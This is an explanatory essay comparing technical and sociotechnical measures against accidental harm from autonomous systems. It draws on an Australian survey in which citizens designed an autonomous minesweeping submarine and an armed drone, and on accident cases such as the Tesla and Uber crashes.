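# Technical and Sociotechnical Responses to the Risk of Accidental Harm from Autonomous Systems

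## How autonomous systems cause accidental harm, and two ways to respond

An autonomous system is a machine that acts or decides with little or no human intervention. Cars that steer themselves, vehicles that search the sea for mines and drones that pick out their own targets are all autonomous to some degree. Such machines can accidentally hurt people, and those who build, buy and regulate them can lower the risk in two broad ways. A technology-centred response improves the machine's technical functioning, for instance with spare batteries or more sensors. A sociotechnical response changes what people or organisations do with the machine, such as who must approve its actions, how crews train or when a commander may send it out.

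This form of the contrast between technical and sociotechnical responses comes from *Autonomous military systems beyond human control* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, de Vries and colleagues, 2024). In its survey, 1,980 Australians improved the design of a minesweeping submarine and an armed drone on a limited budget. The two machines are also useful examples outside the survey because they pose the problem of accidents in very different ways.

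### The submarine and the drone

A group of 17 people, including engineers, lawyers and ethicists, came up with the idea for both machines in a two-hour anonymous online meeting. In *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues (2023) describe how the group listed threats to Australia and then autonomous systems that might counter them. The researchers kept one defensive and one offensive machine to see whether people would want different things from each.

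The submarine clears underwater mines. In its default design, it can detonate a mine by itself once its confidence that it has detected one reaches 99%. The drone drops bombs. Its makers trained it to detect and strike targets without help, and it has hit the intended target in 98% of cases.

These two percentages measure different things. The submarine's 99% is a threshold on the probability, estimated by its software, that an object is a mine. If those estimates are accurate, which is far from certain, at most one detonation in a hundred destroys something other than a mine, usually a rock or a piece of wreckage. We can't tell from the threshold how many mines the submarine misses. The drone's 98% is the share of its past strikes that hit the intended target. If misses are independent of one another, the probability of at least one miss in *n* strikes is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes one half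 at the 35th strike and reaches 87% at the 100th. Even a strike that hits its intended target can cause accidental harm if the target was wrongly chosen.

Both machines were invented for a questionnaire, but they are plausible. *Autonomous mine clearance capability tested in SA* (2022), a notice from South Australia's defence agency, Defence SA, describes a project to clear mines close to shore with swarms of small autonomous vehicles. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues assume that the submarine will seldom meet people in normal circumstances, but that the drone, a weapon against people, will nearly always have some nearby. The assumption about the submarine is reasonable for deep water but looks weaker near the shore, where the South Australian vehicles would supplement the work of Navy divers.

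Autonomy is a matter of degree. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a spectrum from machines under remote control to machines that select and attack targets with no further human intervention. The same submarine has less autonomy if it needs an operator's decision before every detonation than if it needs one only in doubtful cases.

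### What counts as an accident

Accidental harm is harm that neither the system's users nor its makers intended. Weapons need a more specific definition because they hurt people even when they work properly. UNIDIR therefore counts an event as an accident if a weapon harms people whom nobody meant to harm, or harms people at a time or place that nobody intended. If a drone kills the soldiers its commander selected, the harm is intended. If the commander sends the drone to bomb a hospital, that is misuse, and making the drone more accurate would not prevent the harm. If the drone bombs the hospital because its software mislabelled the building as a barracks, the harm is accidental.

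Harm caused by hacking can be seen as either deliberate or accidental. An adversary who takes over the submarine and steers it at a swimmer intends harm, but the navy that owns it and the firm that built it do not. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues count this among the ways the submarine might harm people by accident. Some safety engineers go further and drop the distinction between deliberate and accidental harm. The slides of the *UMich Aero Lecture* define an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, and include losses that someone caused on purpose. That definition suits an engineer who has to keep the submarine under control against every kind of threat. It is less useful for the narrower question here of whether a spare battery or a human decision prevents *mistakes*.

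Accidents arise from hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm in some circumstances. The definition goes back to Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in whole systems. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes her as saying that a hazard leads to an accident when it coincides with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. A submarine that is free to detonate when nobody has checked the water for people is in a hazardous state, even if the water happens to be empty and no accident follows.

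The *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster shows the difference. In 1987 the ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, took in water and capsized, killing 193 people. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, notes that a sister ship had sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its doors open a few years earlier and arrived safely. The hazard was the same on both voyages, but on the later one the water was shallow and the ship was travelling fast, which probably left the people on the car deck too little time to notice the doors and close them. Designers concentrate on hazards such as open doors because they have much more control over them than over conditions such as the depth of the sea.

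A system fails when it loses some of its intended function or cannot perform as its designers intended. UNIDIR takes this definition from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which lists causes ranging from coding errors to enemy jamming. Many failures harm nobody. For example, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe Ukrainian unmanned submarines that carried explosives towards the Russian fleet in 2022, lost their connection and washed ashore harmlessly.

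Whether harm can occur without failure is more contentious. UNIDIR defines accidents as a subset of failures. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object to that way of thinking because components that all work can still interact in unsafe ways. The dispute is partly about what counts as a failure, since the directive's list of causes also includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". But it also matters in practice, because an engineer who looks only for broken parts will miss accidents caused by unsafe interactions between working ones.

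Thomas's *Reliability and System Risk Analysis Workshop* defines reliability as the probability that a component or system performs its specified function for a prescribed time under stated conditions. In symbols, R(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*), where *T* is the time of the first failure. A battery with a reliability of 0.95 over a three-day mission fails on average once in twenty missions.

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether or not the system performs its function. A system can therefore be safe but unreliable, like a submarine that sits in dock with a dead battery, or reliable but unsafe, like one that detonates on schedule beside a diver. Leveson's 1995 definition, which Ladkin reproduces, is the stricter "freedom from accidents or losses". Few machines that move or explode could meet that standard, hence the word "unacceptable" in the first definition. How much harm is acceptable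 is a moral and political question that engineers can inform but not settle, as Dulac and colleagues say.

### Routes to harm

The most familiar kind of accident begins when a component fails, such as when a battery runs down, a motor seizes, or a memory chip corrupts a file. An autonomous submarine carrying explosives might then drift into a shipping lane, or a drone might fall onto a house.

A sensor can miss a diver while working exactly as specified. Sonar detects objects by their echoes, and a person near the seabed may return an echo too faint to stand out, particularly close to shore, which Defence SA describes as a place of tides, waves, currents and low visibility. The submarine's software then makes its decision without any data on the diver.

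A different accident happens when the sensor detects the diver but the classifier, the software that assigns each object to a category, labels the diver a mine. The 99% threshold prevents a detonation if that label gets a low score, but not if it scores above the threshold. Engineers build many classifiers with machine learning, which means they fit a statistical model to a large body of examples and rely on it to give useful answers for new ones. An object unlike any of the examples can still receive a high score. UNIDIR also lists other sources of error, including civilian objects that resemble targets and adversaries who deliberately feed a system false signals.

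Accidental harm can also occur when an operator loses contact with an autonomous system. Operators can control aerial drones by radio or satellite, but communication through water is much harder, which is why underwater vehicles need more autonomy, according to Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Jamming can also cut the link, or a commander may order radio silence to keep an attack secret. If a fishing boat enters the area after launch, or the soldiers in a building leave and a family moves in, the operator cannot call off the strike.

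An autonomous system can also cause harm while working as specified, if it is used in a situation it cannot handle. In May 2016, Joshua Brown died when his Tesla Model S, with its Autopilot feature in use, drove into a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. US investigators found, as Dobbe reports, that the system "was not designed to, and could not" identify a truck crossing the car's path. They also found that Autopilot's design let drivers rely on it too much and use it in ways that went against the manufacturer's guidance.

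Tesla's engineers could at least have known what their system could not detect. When an organisation deploys a machine untested, nobody knows its limits. UNIDIR lists insufficient testing and poor training among the causes of failure. It notes that by 2016 Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company still wanted considerably more testing before production. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine an equivalent programme for weapons that choose their own targets. The drone's 98% is likewise known to hold only for the conditions of its trials. If an air force ran those trials over open desert, the figure for a port city is unknown.

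Real accidents tend to combine several of these causes. For example, a diver might be harmed because they appear only faintly on the sonar, the classifier was not trained on similar echoes, the communications link is down, and the navy skipped trials in murky water to start an exercise on time. Addressing any one of these problems might save the diver but leave the other three to contribute to another accident.

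### Two responses to an overlooked diver

When the sonar misses a diver, the technology-centred response is to fit more sonar sensors, so that the submarine scans the same water from more angles and is more likely to detect a faint echo. This works without a link to shore or human attention, but it fails if the classifier then labels the new echo a mine.

A sociotechnical response is to require an operator's permission before each detonation. The submarine transmits its sonar picture and waits for the operator to approve or refuse. This requires a working link through water, and a diver who is missing from the sonar data will also be missing from the operator's screen. But the operator may know things that sonar cannot detect, such as that a dive team left the ship twenty minutes ago. The navy could also forbid diving in the area while the submarine is at work, which is a sociotechnical response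 that does not involve the operator.

Technical and sociotechnical responses can be combined. The 17 people who proposed the machines wanted "heaps of sensors" on the mine-clearing vessel, a human in the loop and thorough testing. In practice, budgets, deadlines and beliefs about whether machines or people are easier to improve force a choice between the two.

### Where the two ideas come from

Those convictions are older than autonomous weapons. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems are hard because solving them requires many people to behave differently, while solving a technological problem involves far fewer decisions. He called an invention that gets round a social problem a "Technological Fix", a term that Johnston (2018), in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, dates to 1965. One of his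 examples, which he credited to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, was that a safer car cuts traffic deaths faster and probably more surely than a campaign for careful driving. But Weinberg thought such fixes tend to be incomplete and to replace one social problem with another, and he conceded that technology "will never replace social engineering".

The word "sociotechnical" comes from research in British coal mines. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls how in 1949 he and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, began to study a seam in South Yorkshire for the Tavistock Institute, a social research body in London. Small groups of miners there ran their own shifts and swapped jobs among themselves. Absenteeism was low, productivity high and accidents infrequent, in sharp contrast to the rest of the pit, where mechanisation had given each man a single task under close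 supervision. Trist concluded that an organisation does best when its social arrangements and equipment fit each other. This is thin evidence about safety, because he gives no accident figures and the new seam also had better roof control, which may itself have prevented some accidents.

Trist wanted engineers and managers to design the technical and social sides together. In the debate over autonomous systems, the two sides now compete for the same money, which raises two questions. The first is who favours better machines, who favours changes in what people do, and why. The second is whether their reasons are sound and the measure each group prefers does prevent the harm it fears.

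## Where the line between technical and sociotechnical measures runs

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues count batteries, sensors and geographical restrictions as technical measures, and human control and a domestic supply chain as sociotechnical ones. They call video recordings of the drone's strikes "nontechnical" and then group them with the sociotechnical measures. They use these labels to interpret their results but explain only the label "technical", saying that a technical measure directly improves the technical functioning of the system.

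That explanation suits a battery better than a geographical restriction, which keeps a drone out of places where it could fly. The sorting also leaves out three of the drone's seven optional features: a swarm mode, a clasp for spreading seeds and an emergency communication system. The swarm mode and the clasp are clearly technical, though the clasp has nothing to do with accidents. The communication system, which one respondent called essential in case of "friendly fire", is harder to classify because it can stop friendly fire only if someone is listening at the other end.

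Some of the awkwardness probably comes from how the survey turned proposals into features. According to Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, the 17 people who proposed the drone wanted its owners to release videos for third parties to review, and to set criteria and limits for its use. Both are actions an organisation takes, but the survey offered a camera and a geographical restriction, which a buyer can add to a drone.

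### Three ways to draw the line

One way to sort measures is by what they change. A new battery changes the machine, while a rule against diving near the submarine changes what people do. Another is by who, apart from those doing routine maintenance, must act for the measure to work once the machine is in service. The battery supplies power whether or not anyone is paying attention, but the rule fails if a diver ignores it. A third is by the route to harm they block. Some routes begin in the machine, such as a power failure, and others begin with people, such as a commander who sends the drone into conditions it cannot handle.

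The table applies all three to the main features in the survey and to three other devices: a parachute for the drone, a button that lets an operator stop the drone remotely, and a camera that checks whether the person supervising a self-driving test car (the safety driver) is watching the road.

| Measure | What changes | Who must act in service | Route to harm it blocks | Label in the Australian study |
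|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare battery | The machine | Nobody | Power failure | Technical |
| More sonar sensors | The machine | Nobody | Overlooked diver | Technical |
| Geographical limit in software | The machine | Nobody, after someone draws it | Use in the wrong place | Technical |
| Operator's approval | The machine and the operator's duties | The operator | Overlooked diver, wrong label | Sociotechnical |
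| Video recording | The machine | Reviewers, afterwards | Repetition of an earlier error | Nontechnical |
| Domestic supply chain | The navy's purchasing | Nobody | None directly | Sociotechnical |
| Parachute | The machine | Nobody or the crew, depending on design | None, but it softens a fall | Not in the study |
| Remote stop button | The machine | The operator | Any error the operator sees in time | Not in the study |
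| Camera on the safety driver | The machine | The driver and a supervisor | Inattentive supervision | Not in the study |

The simplest way to sort measures is by what they change, but this works badly for measures that depend on a person. A camera and a stop button both count as technical because they are hardware. An operator's approval is both technical and sociotechnical, since engineers must program a drone to wait for an answer and somebody must be on duty to give one.

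Sorting by route to harm groups measures that most people would want to keep apart. More sonar and an operator's approval both guard against a diver whom the submarine fails to detect. That route begins in the machine, so both would count as technical. The same problem arises with the self-driving Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the phrase "a layer of safety redundancy" both for the factory-fitted emergency braking that Uber had switched off and for the second human operator whom Uber had removed from its cars. Either might have detected a pedestrian whom the driving software failed to recognise. Sorting by route helps a buyer see which measures can substitute for each other, but it doesn't separate changes to machines from changes to what people do.

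Sorting measures by who must act comes closest to what Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues did, although the supply chain clearly doesn't fit. Batteries, sensors and software limits work unattended, while approvals and recordings need someone to act. This sorting also fits the definition of a sociotechnical response as one that lowers risk by changing what people do, because a stop button works only when somebody presses it.

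### Cameras, boundaries and supply chains

Some respondents told Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues that they wanted video as proof that the drone had hit the right target, or as evidence of war crimes. Others wanted to learn from the footage and improve the drone. A recording cannot help the people in the first building that the drone bombs by mistake. It can prevent a repetition, but only if somebody watches it, finds the error and has the authority to act on it. If engineers then correct the software, a sociotechnical measure has led to a technical one.

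Uber's test cars show how much a driver-facing camera depends on someone reviewing the footage. The cars had these cameras before the fatal crash, but supervisors told NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos, and spot-checks usually followed a report that someone had broken a rule. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's checks caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had examined footage of the driver in the fatal crash, who was streaming a video on a phone for the whole trip.

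After the crash, Uber fitted cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor, who examines the video. Software now detects the inattention, which is a technical improvement. But the chime does not slow the car, so it works only if the driver looks up, and the report works only if the supervisor follows it up. The new camera is therefore still a sociotechnical measure, although it requires much less of supervisors than the old one. The NTSB lists it under "operational safety" and puts changes to the car's automatic braking under "technical performance".

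A geographical limit can be either a rule or a piece of software. EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), guidance on drones from the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists limits on place and time under "operational restrictions", such as flying over a market square only when it is not crowded. In a separate document on how large an area a crashing drone endangers, EASA distinguishes a speed limit that the pilot must obey from one that a technical device enforces. By the same distinction, a boundary on a pilot's map is sociotechnical, while software that prevents the drone from crossing it is technical, even though a person had to draw the boundary. That person acts once, before the flight, and the software then enforces the boundary along with any mistakes in it, so if the map omits a new refugee camp, the software will let the drone fly there.

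What happens at the boundary also matters. Uber's software would not drive outside the area the company had mapped. It handed control back to the driver before the car left that area, so beyond the boundary the limit relied on a person rather than on software. The armed drone has nobody aboard, so it would have to turn back or land by itself.

The oddest case is the domestic supply chain, a feature that raises the share of the submarine's components that come from Australia and its allies, to 60% at most. It could be called sociotechnical because it changes what the navy buys, but a locally made component works without anyone having to do anything at sea. The reasons that Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report for choosing it are mostly about jobs, untrustworthy foreign partners and the danger of losing supplies. The feature might prevent accidents indirectly if spare parts arrive sooner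 or a hostile supplier has less opportunity to plant a fault, but it might also cause some if the local component is less reliable. Self-sufficiency may be a good reason to buy locally, but the link to accidental harm is too weak for the feature to count as much of a response to it.

### The parachute and the stop button

A parachute changes the drone, but the parachute's design determines whether anyone must act. EASA's criteria for devices that soften a crash cover their technical design, the procedures for using them and the crew's training. Passive devices need no activation, so crews need no training to activate them. *M2*, the British Civil Aviation Authority's version of the same criteria, gives the example of a structure that breaks up on impact.

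Both agencies recognise two levels of protection, which reduce the risk to people on the ground by about 90% and about 99%. Where a device needs activation, they require it to be automatic for the higher level. CAA combines the reduction in risk when the device works with the probability that it works. If *p* is the probability that the parachute opens in time and *e* is the share of deaths it prevents when it does, the risk falls by *p* × *e*. Even a parachute that prevents every death once it is open (*e* = 1) must open in time in 99 falls out of 100 to reach the higher level. With manual activation, a crew member would have to notice the failure and react that reliably. EASA adds that automation may be necessary when reaction time is critical or when the operator cannot tell that the drone needs its parachute.

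A parachute makes a drone's fall less deadly once the operator or the software has lost control, but it does not prevent any of the causes of the fall. It is also useless when a drone bombs the wrong building, because that drone is flying normally.

The remote stop button is a technical measure because it changes the equipment, but it is also sociotechnical because it gives a person more control and relies on that person to act. Dobbe lists four things that a person or machine controlling a system needs: a goal, a way to affect the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. The button supplies only the way to affect the system, so an operator without a live picture of the target cannot know when to press it.

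Even an attentive operator takes time to react. EASA calculates the distance a drone covers in that time as *S* = *V* × *t*, where *V* is the drone's speed and *t* is the reaction time, and assumes one second if a person must start the manoeuvre. A fixed-wing drone flying at 30 metres per second therefore travels 30 metres before it begins to turn back. In the agency's worked example, the turn itself takes another 159 metres, so replacing an attentive pilot with software would shorten the total only a little, though it would save far more distance if the pilot were looking elsewhere.

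EASA notes that when designers combine a parachute with the function that keeps a drone inside its permitted area, that function usually triggers the parachute. The combination is entirely technical if software detects that the drone has strayed and ends the flight, but sociotechnical if a pilot has to notice and press a button.

### Two neighbouring distinctions

Occupational safety has a similar division. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Hierarchy of Controls* ranks five ways of protecting workers, from generally most to least effective: eliminating the hazard; substituting something safer; engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation; administrative controls, such as training and job rotation; and protective equipment. Engineering controls rank above administrative ones because they work "without significant human interaction", so the distinction here also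 depends on who must act. Limiting access to a dangerous area counts as an administrative control.

Technical measures are not always better than sociotechnical ones. If a navy decides never to use the submarine where people dive, it eliminates the hazard to divers, which is the most effective kind of control in the hierarchy, even though the decision changes only what people do with the machine. Protective equipment, such as helmets and gloves, is hardware, but it ranks last because it protects only workers who use it correctly and consistently. The hierarchy also deals with hazards in workplaces, where managers can train and supervise the people at risk, whereas an air force cannot do that for the inhabitants of a city.

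The other neighbouring distinction concerns whole systems. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) criticises Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978, on which more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a system can have a lot of both. A phone camera, for example, sets its focus and exposure automatically, but the user decides what to photograph and can move the focus by touching the screen. An airbag has high automation and low human control because there is no time to consult the driver. A piano has low automation and high human control, and a land mine has little of either.

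A technical measure can increase or reduce human control. A stop button increases it, while an interlock, a device that blocks an action until some condition holds, reduces it. Shneiderman gives the example of aircraft on which pilots can engage reverse thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground. Buying more sonar for the submarine doesn't change how much control the operator has, so it is compatible with requiring the operator's approval for every detonation. Shneiderman argues that high levels of both control and autonomy usually make a system safer, except in tasks that need rapid action, including some defensive weapons. The argument rests mainly on examples, and Shneiderman accepts that researchers still need to develop objective measures of control and autonomy.

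### Whether any fix is purely technical

System-safety researchers reject the idea of a purely technical fix. Dobbe defines an AI system as a combination of technical artefacts, people and institutions and, following Leveson, treats safety as a property that emerges from all of them together. On this view, no choice about the algorithm alone can make the system safe, and an accident involves the entire sociotechnical system even if it begins with a broken part.

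This serious objection applies even to the spare battery, which looks like the most technical measure. If the crew keeps a second battery in reserve, the submarine is less likely to lose power. But one respondent quoted by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues wanted more batteries so that the submarine could stay out for three days without returning to recharge. If the navy plans its missions on that basis, the second battery is no longer spare, and the submarine may be as likely to run out of power as before.

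The objection is right about systems, but measures can still be distinguished. Adding a battery and requiring an operator's approval are different changes, with different costs and ways of failing. Dobbe relies on a similar distinction when listing ways to enforce safety, which include physical design, organisational rules, government regulation and culture. For the Tesla that failed to detect a truck in Florida, Dobbe suggests either redesigning the vision system to detect such predictable obstacles or confining it to situations in which its errors are not dangerous. The redesign would be technology-centred. The confinement would be technology-centred if the software enforced it and sociotechnical if the driver did.

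Sorting measures into technical and sociotechnical also doesn't commit anyone to the view that one kind is enough. Boshuijzen-van Burken has written elsewhere that responsible development of autonomous systems in defence includes "both social structures and technical design". Knowing which kind a measure is does little to show how much it lowers the risk. For example, whether a second battery makes the submarine safer depends on how long the navy then sends it out.

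## What Australians chose when they had to design the machines

Most of the 1,980 Australians whom Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues surveyed chose a little of every option for the submarine, and nearly three quarters chose not to require a human decision for the drone. The researchers concluded that people who accept autonomy are technology-centred and want to "get the technology right", while a minority distrusts machines and prefers sociotechnical measures. The survey provides fairly good evidence that people who ask for human control tend to distrust autonomous machines, but much weaker evidence that people choose batteries and sensors to prevent accidents.

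### How the survey worked

In the survey method, participatory value evaluation, people choose among options under a budget and explain their choices. Researchers developed it to find out which public policies citizens value. *Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE)* (Boxebeld, Mouter and van Exel, 2023) describes a Dutch version about COVID-19, in which people chose which lockdown restrictions to relax but could increase the pressure on the healthcare system by at most 50%.

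In an ordinary opinion poll, people can rate human control, reliability and low cost as all very important, but a budget forces them to choose. The choices in the Australian survey were still hypothetical, since nobody paid for the submarine or lived where the drone operated. Boxebeld and colleagues think the method resembles real policy decisions more closely than rival surveys do, but note that nobody had yet tested whether respondents or policymakers experience it that way. They also suspect that respondents find it harder because they see all the options at once.

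To draw up the options, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues interviewed seven people from industry, universities and non-governmental organisations, then held the meeting that proposed the two machines. The 17 people at the meeting listed 51 values that an autonomous system might serve, such as transparency, security and accountability. The researchers turned the values attached to each machine into features, some of which they devised themselves, and asked experts whether the features and their costs were plausible. They included former military people but left out serving members of the Australian Defence Force, which might operate the machines, because including them would have delayed ethics approval.

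The survey belongs to a larger project on value sensitive design, an approach in which designers consider moral values from the start. In a primer on the approach, Boshuijzen-van Burken (2023) assumes that using weapons is not wrong in itself if they promote justice and stay within the law, but accepts that others may disagree. The design tasks reflect this assumption. Respondents could improve the drone or leave it unchanged, but were not given the option of scrapping it.

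For the submarine, each respondent set four sliders, each with four positions, to choose the number of batteries, the number of sonar sensors, the amount of human control, and the share of components from Australia and its allies. For the drone, respondents could tick any of seven boxes. They could click on a symbol beside each feature to read about its advantages and disadvantages. According to UNSW (2023), the university that ran the project, a meter showed the cost of each choice and turned red when the design became too expensive. Respondents could afford about a quarter of the available options and could not submit a design that exceeded the budget. They then wrote down their reasons.

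UNSW invited all Australians to take part, but the published results come from an online panel run by the firm Dynata, whose members answered between 13 March and 22 May 2023. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues divided the respondents into 42 groups by gender, age and education, and weighted each group's answers by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. For example, if young women with degrees made up 4% of Australians but 5% of respondents, each of their answers would count as 0.8 of an answer.

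Weighting cannot correct for differences the researchers did not measure. People who join online panels may be more comfortable with technology than people who don't, which matters in a survey about trusting machines. The researchers also note that the format may not have suited blind people, and that they tried but failed to discuss the design with neurodiverse and Indigenous people.

Researchers who use this survey method normally vary the details of the options at random to estimate how much each detail affects people's choices. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report no such variation. Their results therefore can't show whether people would want less human control over a drone that hit its target in 99.9% of cases instead of 98%, a question that experiments with varying error rates can address.

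The Australians also had a fixed budget, so someone who wanted the most human control and the most batteries, sensors and local components had to give something up. In other surveys, which Boxebeld and colleagues describe, respondents could raise the budget by accepting higher taxes. Some of the apparent conflict between technical and sociotechnical measures therefore comes from the size of the budget.

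The researchers who ran the survey have an interest in its success. Boxebeld and colleagues disclose that one of them, Niek Mouter, owns shares in Populytics, a company that sells the method. Two others work there, and the Australian government funded the study through a defence research centre. These ties are a reason for some caution about the researchers' conclusion that the method worked well, but they hardly affect the counts of what people chose.

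### What people thought before they started designing

When asked before the design tasks, 54% of respondents supported developing autonomous technologies "that can detect and strike a target", and 13% did not know. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the remaining 33% as opposed, but this includes the 25% of all respondents who opposed such technologies *unless* they are better than humans at detecting and striking targets. Only 8% opposed them even then. So up to 79% might accept a machine that outperformed people.

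The survey also asked respondents how safe they felt, whether they would support a son or daughter joining the military and whether the government should spend more on defence. The researchers used these answers, together with gender, age, education and region, to see what kinds of people made which choices.

### How the model forms clusters

To find patterns in the designs, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues used latent class cluster analysis. The model assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, or clusters, and that the members of a cluster all have the same probability of choosing each option. If π_c is the share of people in cluster *c*, the probability of a complete set of choices *y* is

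P(*y*) = Σ_c π_c × Π_j P(*y_j* | *c*),

where P(*y_j* | *c*) is the probability that a member of cluster *c* makes choice *y_j* on feature *j*. A computer searches for the cluster sizes and probabilities that make the actual choices most likely. It can then calculate how likely each person is to belong to each cluster. Suppose that there are two clusters of equal size, and that 80% of people in one and 20% in the other buy batteries. Someone who buys batteries then has an 80% chance of belonging to the cluster that likes them.

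A model with more clusters can always fit the data at least as well, so the researchers needed a penalty for complexity. They used the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*,

where *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates, *n* is the number of people and *L* is the likelihood of the data under the model. Lower is better. For the submarine, four clusters scored 14,833, against 15,017 for three and 14,899 for five. For the drone, three clusters scored 15,143, against 15,166 for two and 15,268 for four.

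The clusters summarise patterns in the choices. Two people in the same cluster may have chosen alike for quite different reasons.

### The submarine

Of the respondents, 31% added no human control to the submarine. Another 61% chose the smallest increase, which requires an operator's permission when the submarine is less than 99% certain that it has found a mine. A further 6% required permission for every detonation, and another 1% also added hourly monitoring.

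The popular small increase may do less than it appears to. The submarine can still detonate without permission once its certainty reaches 99%. Asking an operator about doubtful objects is a safeguard only if the submarine would otherwise have detonated some of them. If it would have left them all alone, asking can only add detonations. Either way, 92% of respondents let the submarine detonate by itself when it is confident, which includes cases where its software has confidently mistaken a diver for a mine.

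The table below shows the four clusters. Each feature's score runs from 0, when everyone left the slider at its lowest position, to 100, when everyone moved it to the highest. A score of 33 corresponds to the second position and 67 to the third. The last column gives the share of each cluster that supported developing autonomous technologies that detect and strike targets.

| Submarine cluster | Share of respondents | Batteries | Human control | Sensors | Local and allied components | Support for autonomous weapons |
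|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little of everything | 69% | 30 | 27 | 40 | 43 | 55% |
| Batteries first | 15% | 69 | 8 | 38 | 28 | 65% |
| Human control first | 8% | 16 | 71 | 17 | 18 | 33% |
| Almost nothing | 9% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 44% |

Over two thirds of respondents belong to the cluster that spread its money across all four features, buying slightly more sensors and local components than batteries or human control. This is probably the survey's most important result for the debate over technical and sociotechnical measures, because it means most people combined the two when they could buy them in small amounts.

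The batteries-first cluster comes closest to what Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues mean by technology-centred. Its members bought far more batteries than anyone else and nearly as many sensors as the largest cluster. Their score of 8 for human control implies that at least about three quarters of them added no human control.

The human-control-first cluster is about half that size. Its average of 71 is just above the point where the submarine always needs permission. Only 7% of all respondents went that far, so this cluster of 8% must consist largely of them. Its members divided the rest of their money almost equally among the other features. They were much less likely than the batteries-first cluster to support autonomous weapons, but a third of them did.

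Members of the last cluster added almost no features, perhaps because they had trouble with the sliders, wanted none of the features or did not take the survey seriously. Over nine in ten of them left the human-control slider at its lowest position, so they make up about 8 percentage points of the 31% of respondents who added no human control. Some of the apparent public acceptance of a fully autonomous submarine may therefore reflect a lack of interest in the survey.

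Only two traits significantly predicted which cluster people belonged to: their opinion of autonomous systems and whether they would support a child joining the military. In the human-control-first cluster, 33% would strongly support a child who joined, against 26% or 27% in the other three, so people can evidently want an operator to approve every detonation and still be enthusiastic about the armed forces. Gender, age, education, region and support for military spending did not significantly predict membership.

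### The drone

Respondents most often chose video recordings for the drone, followed closely by an emergency communication system. Human-assisted decision making ranked fourth of the seven features. The table gives the percentage of people who chose each feature, among all respondents and in each of the three clusters.

| Drone feature | All respondents | No human control (58%) | Emergency communication (23%) | Human control (19%) |
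|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recordings of bombings | 40 | 42 | 34 | 38 |
| Emergency communication system | 39 | 28 | 100 | 0 |
| Extra battery power | 32 | 45 | 0 | 29 |
| Human-assisted decision making | 28 | 0 | 42 | 99 |
| Geographical restriction | 26 | 30 | 16 | 23 |
| Clasp for spreading seeds | 18 | 25 | 0 | 18 |
| Swarm mode | 10 | 16 | 3 | 0 |

Respondents' clusters depend almost entirely on whether they ticked two boxes, human-assisted decision making and emergency communication. Everyone who ticked both is in the emergency-communication cluster, and everyone who ticked only the first of the two is in the human-control cluster. A third of the people who wanted human assistance are therefore outside the human-control cluster, which Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues use to explain why people want it.

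Support for autonomous weapons was 59% in the cluster without human control, 49% in the emergency-communication cluster and 46% in the human-control cluster. These differences are in the same direction as those for the submarine, but much smaller. Nearly half of the human-control cluster supported weapons that detect and strike targets, even though they paid for human help with the drone's decisions.

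Attitudes to a child joining the military again predicted which cluster people belonged to. In the human-control cluster, 22% would suggest a different occupation, compared with 13% in the cluster without human control. How safe people felt also predicted membership, which it had not for the submarine. In the emergency-communication cluster, 32% felt unsafe or very unsafe, compared with 25% in the cluster without human control and 23% in the human-control cluster. People who feel unsafe would understandably want a way to communicate in an emergency, but this has little to do with whether they trust the drone. Gender, age, education and region did not significantly predict membership here either.

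### The reasons people gave

Two researchers independently read the reasons the first 300 respondents wrote, compared the themes they found and agreed on a common list. They then used it to classify the reasons of 700 respondents. They describe some themes as frequent but give no counts, so the quotations show what some people thought but not how many agreed.

People who bought batteries and sensors for the submarine often trusted it to run without an operator as long as it worked well. One wrote that "As long as the device is reliable and sensitive then autonomous functionality is fine". Another had bought reliability and sensitivity "so it doesn't need personal input". Their view is similar to that of the quarter of respondents who would accept autonomous weapons only if the weapons outperformed humans.

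Respondents' distrust of machines varied. Those who added a moderate amount of human control wrote that artificial intelligence can't always make the best decisions or that people sometimes need to correct a technical error. Those who chose the maximum tended to reject automation altogether, and some feared that machines would "take over the world". However, one respondent who claimed to trust the machines still wanted human control as protection against cyberattacks, so an operator may be useful even to someone who thinks the submarine works well.

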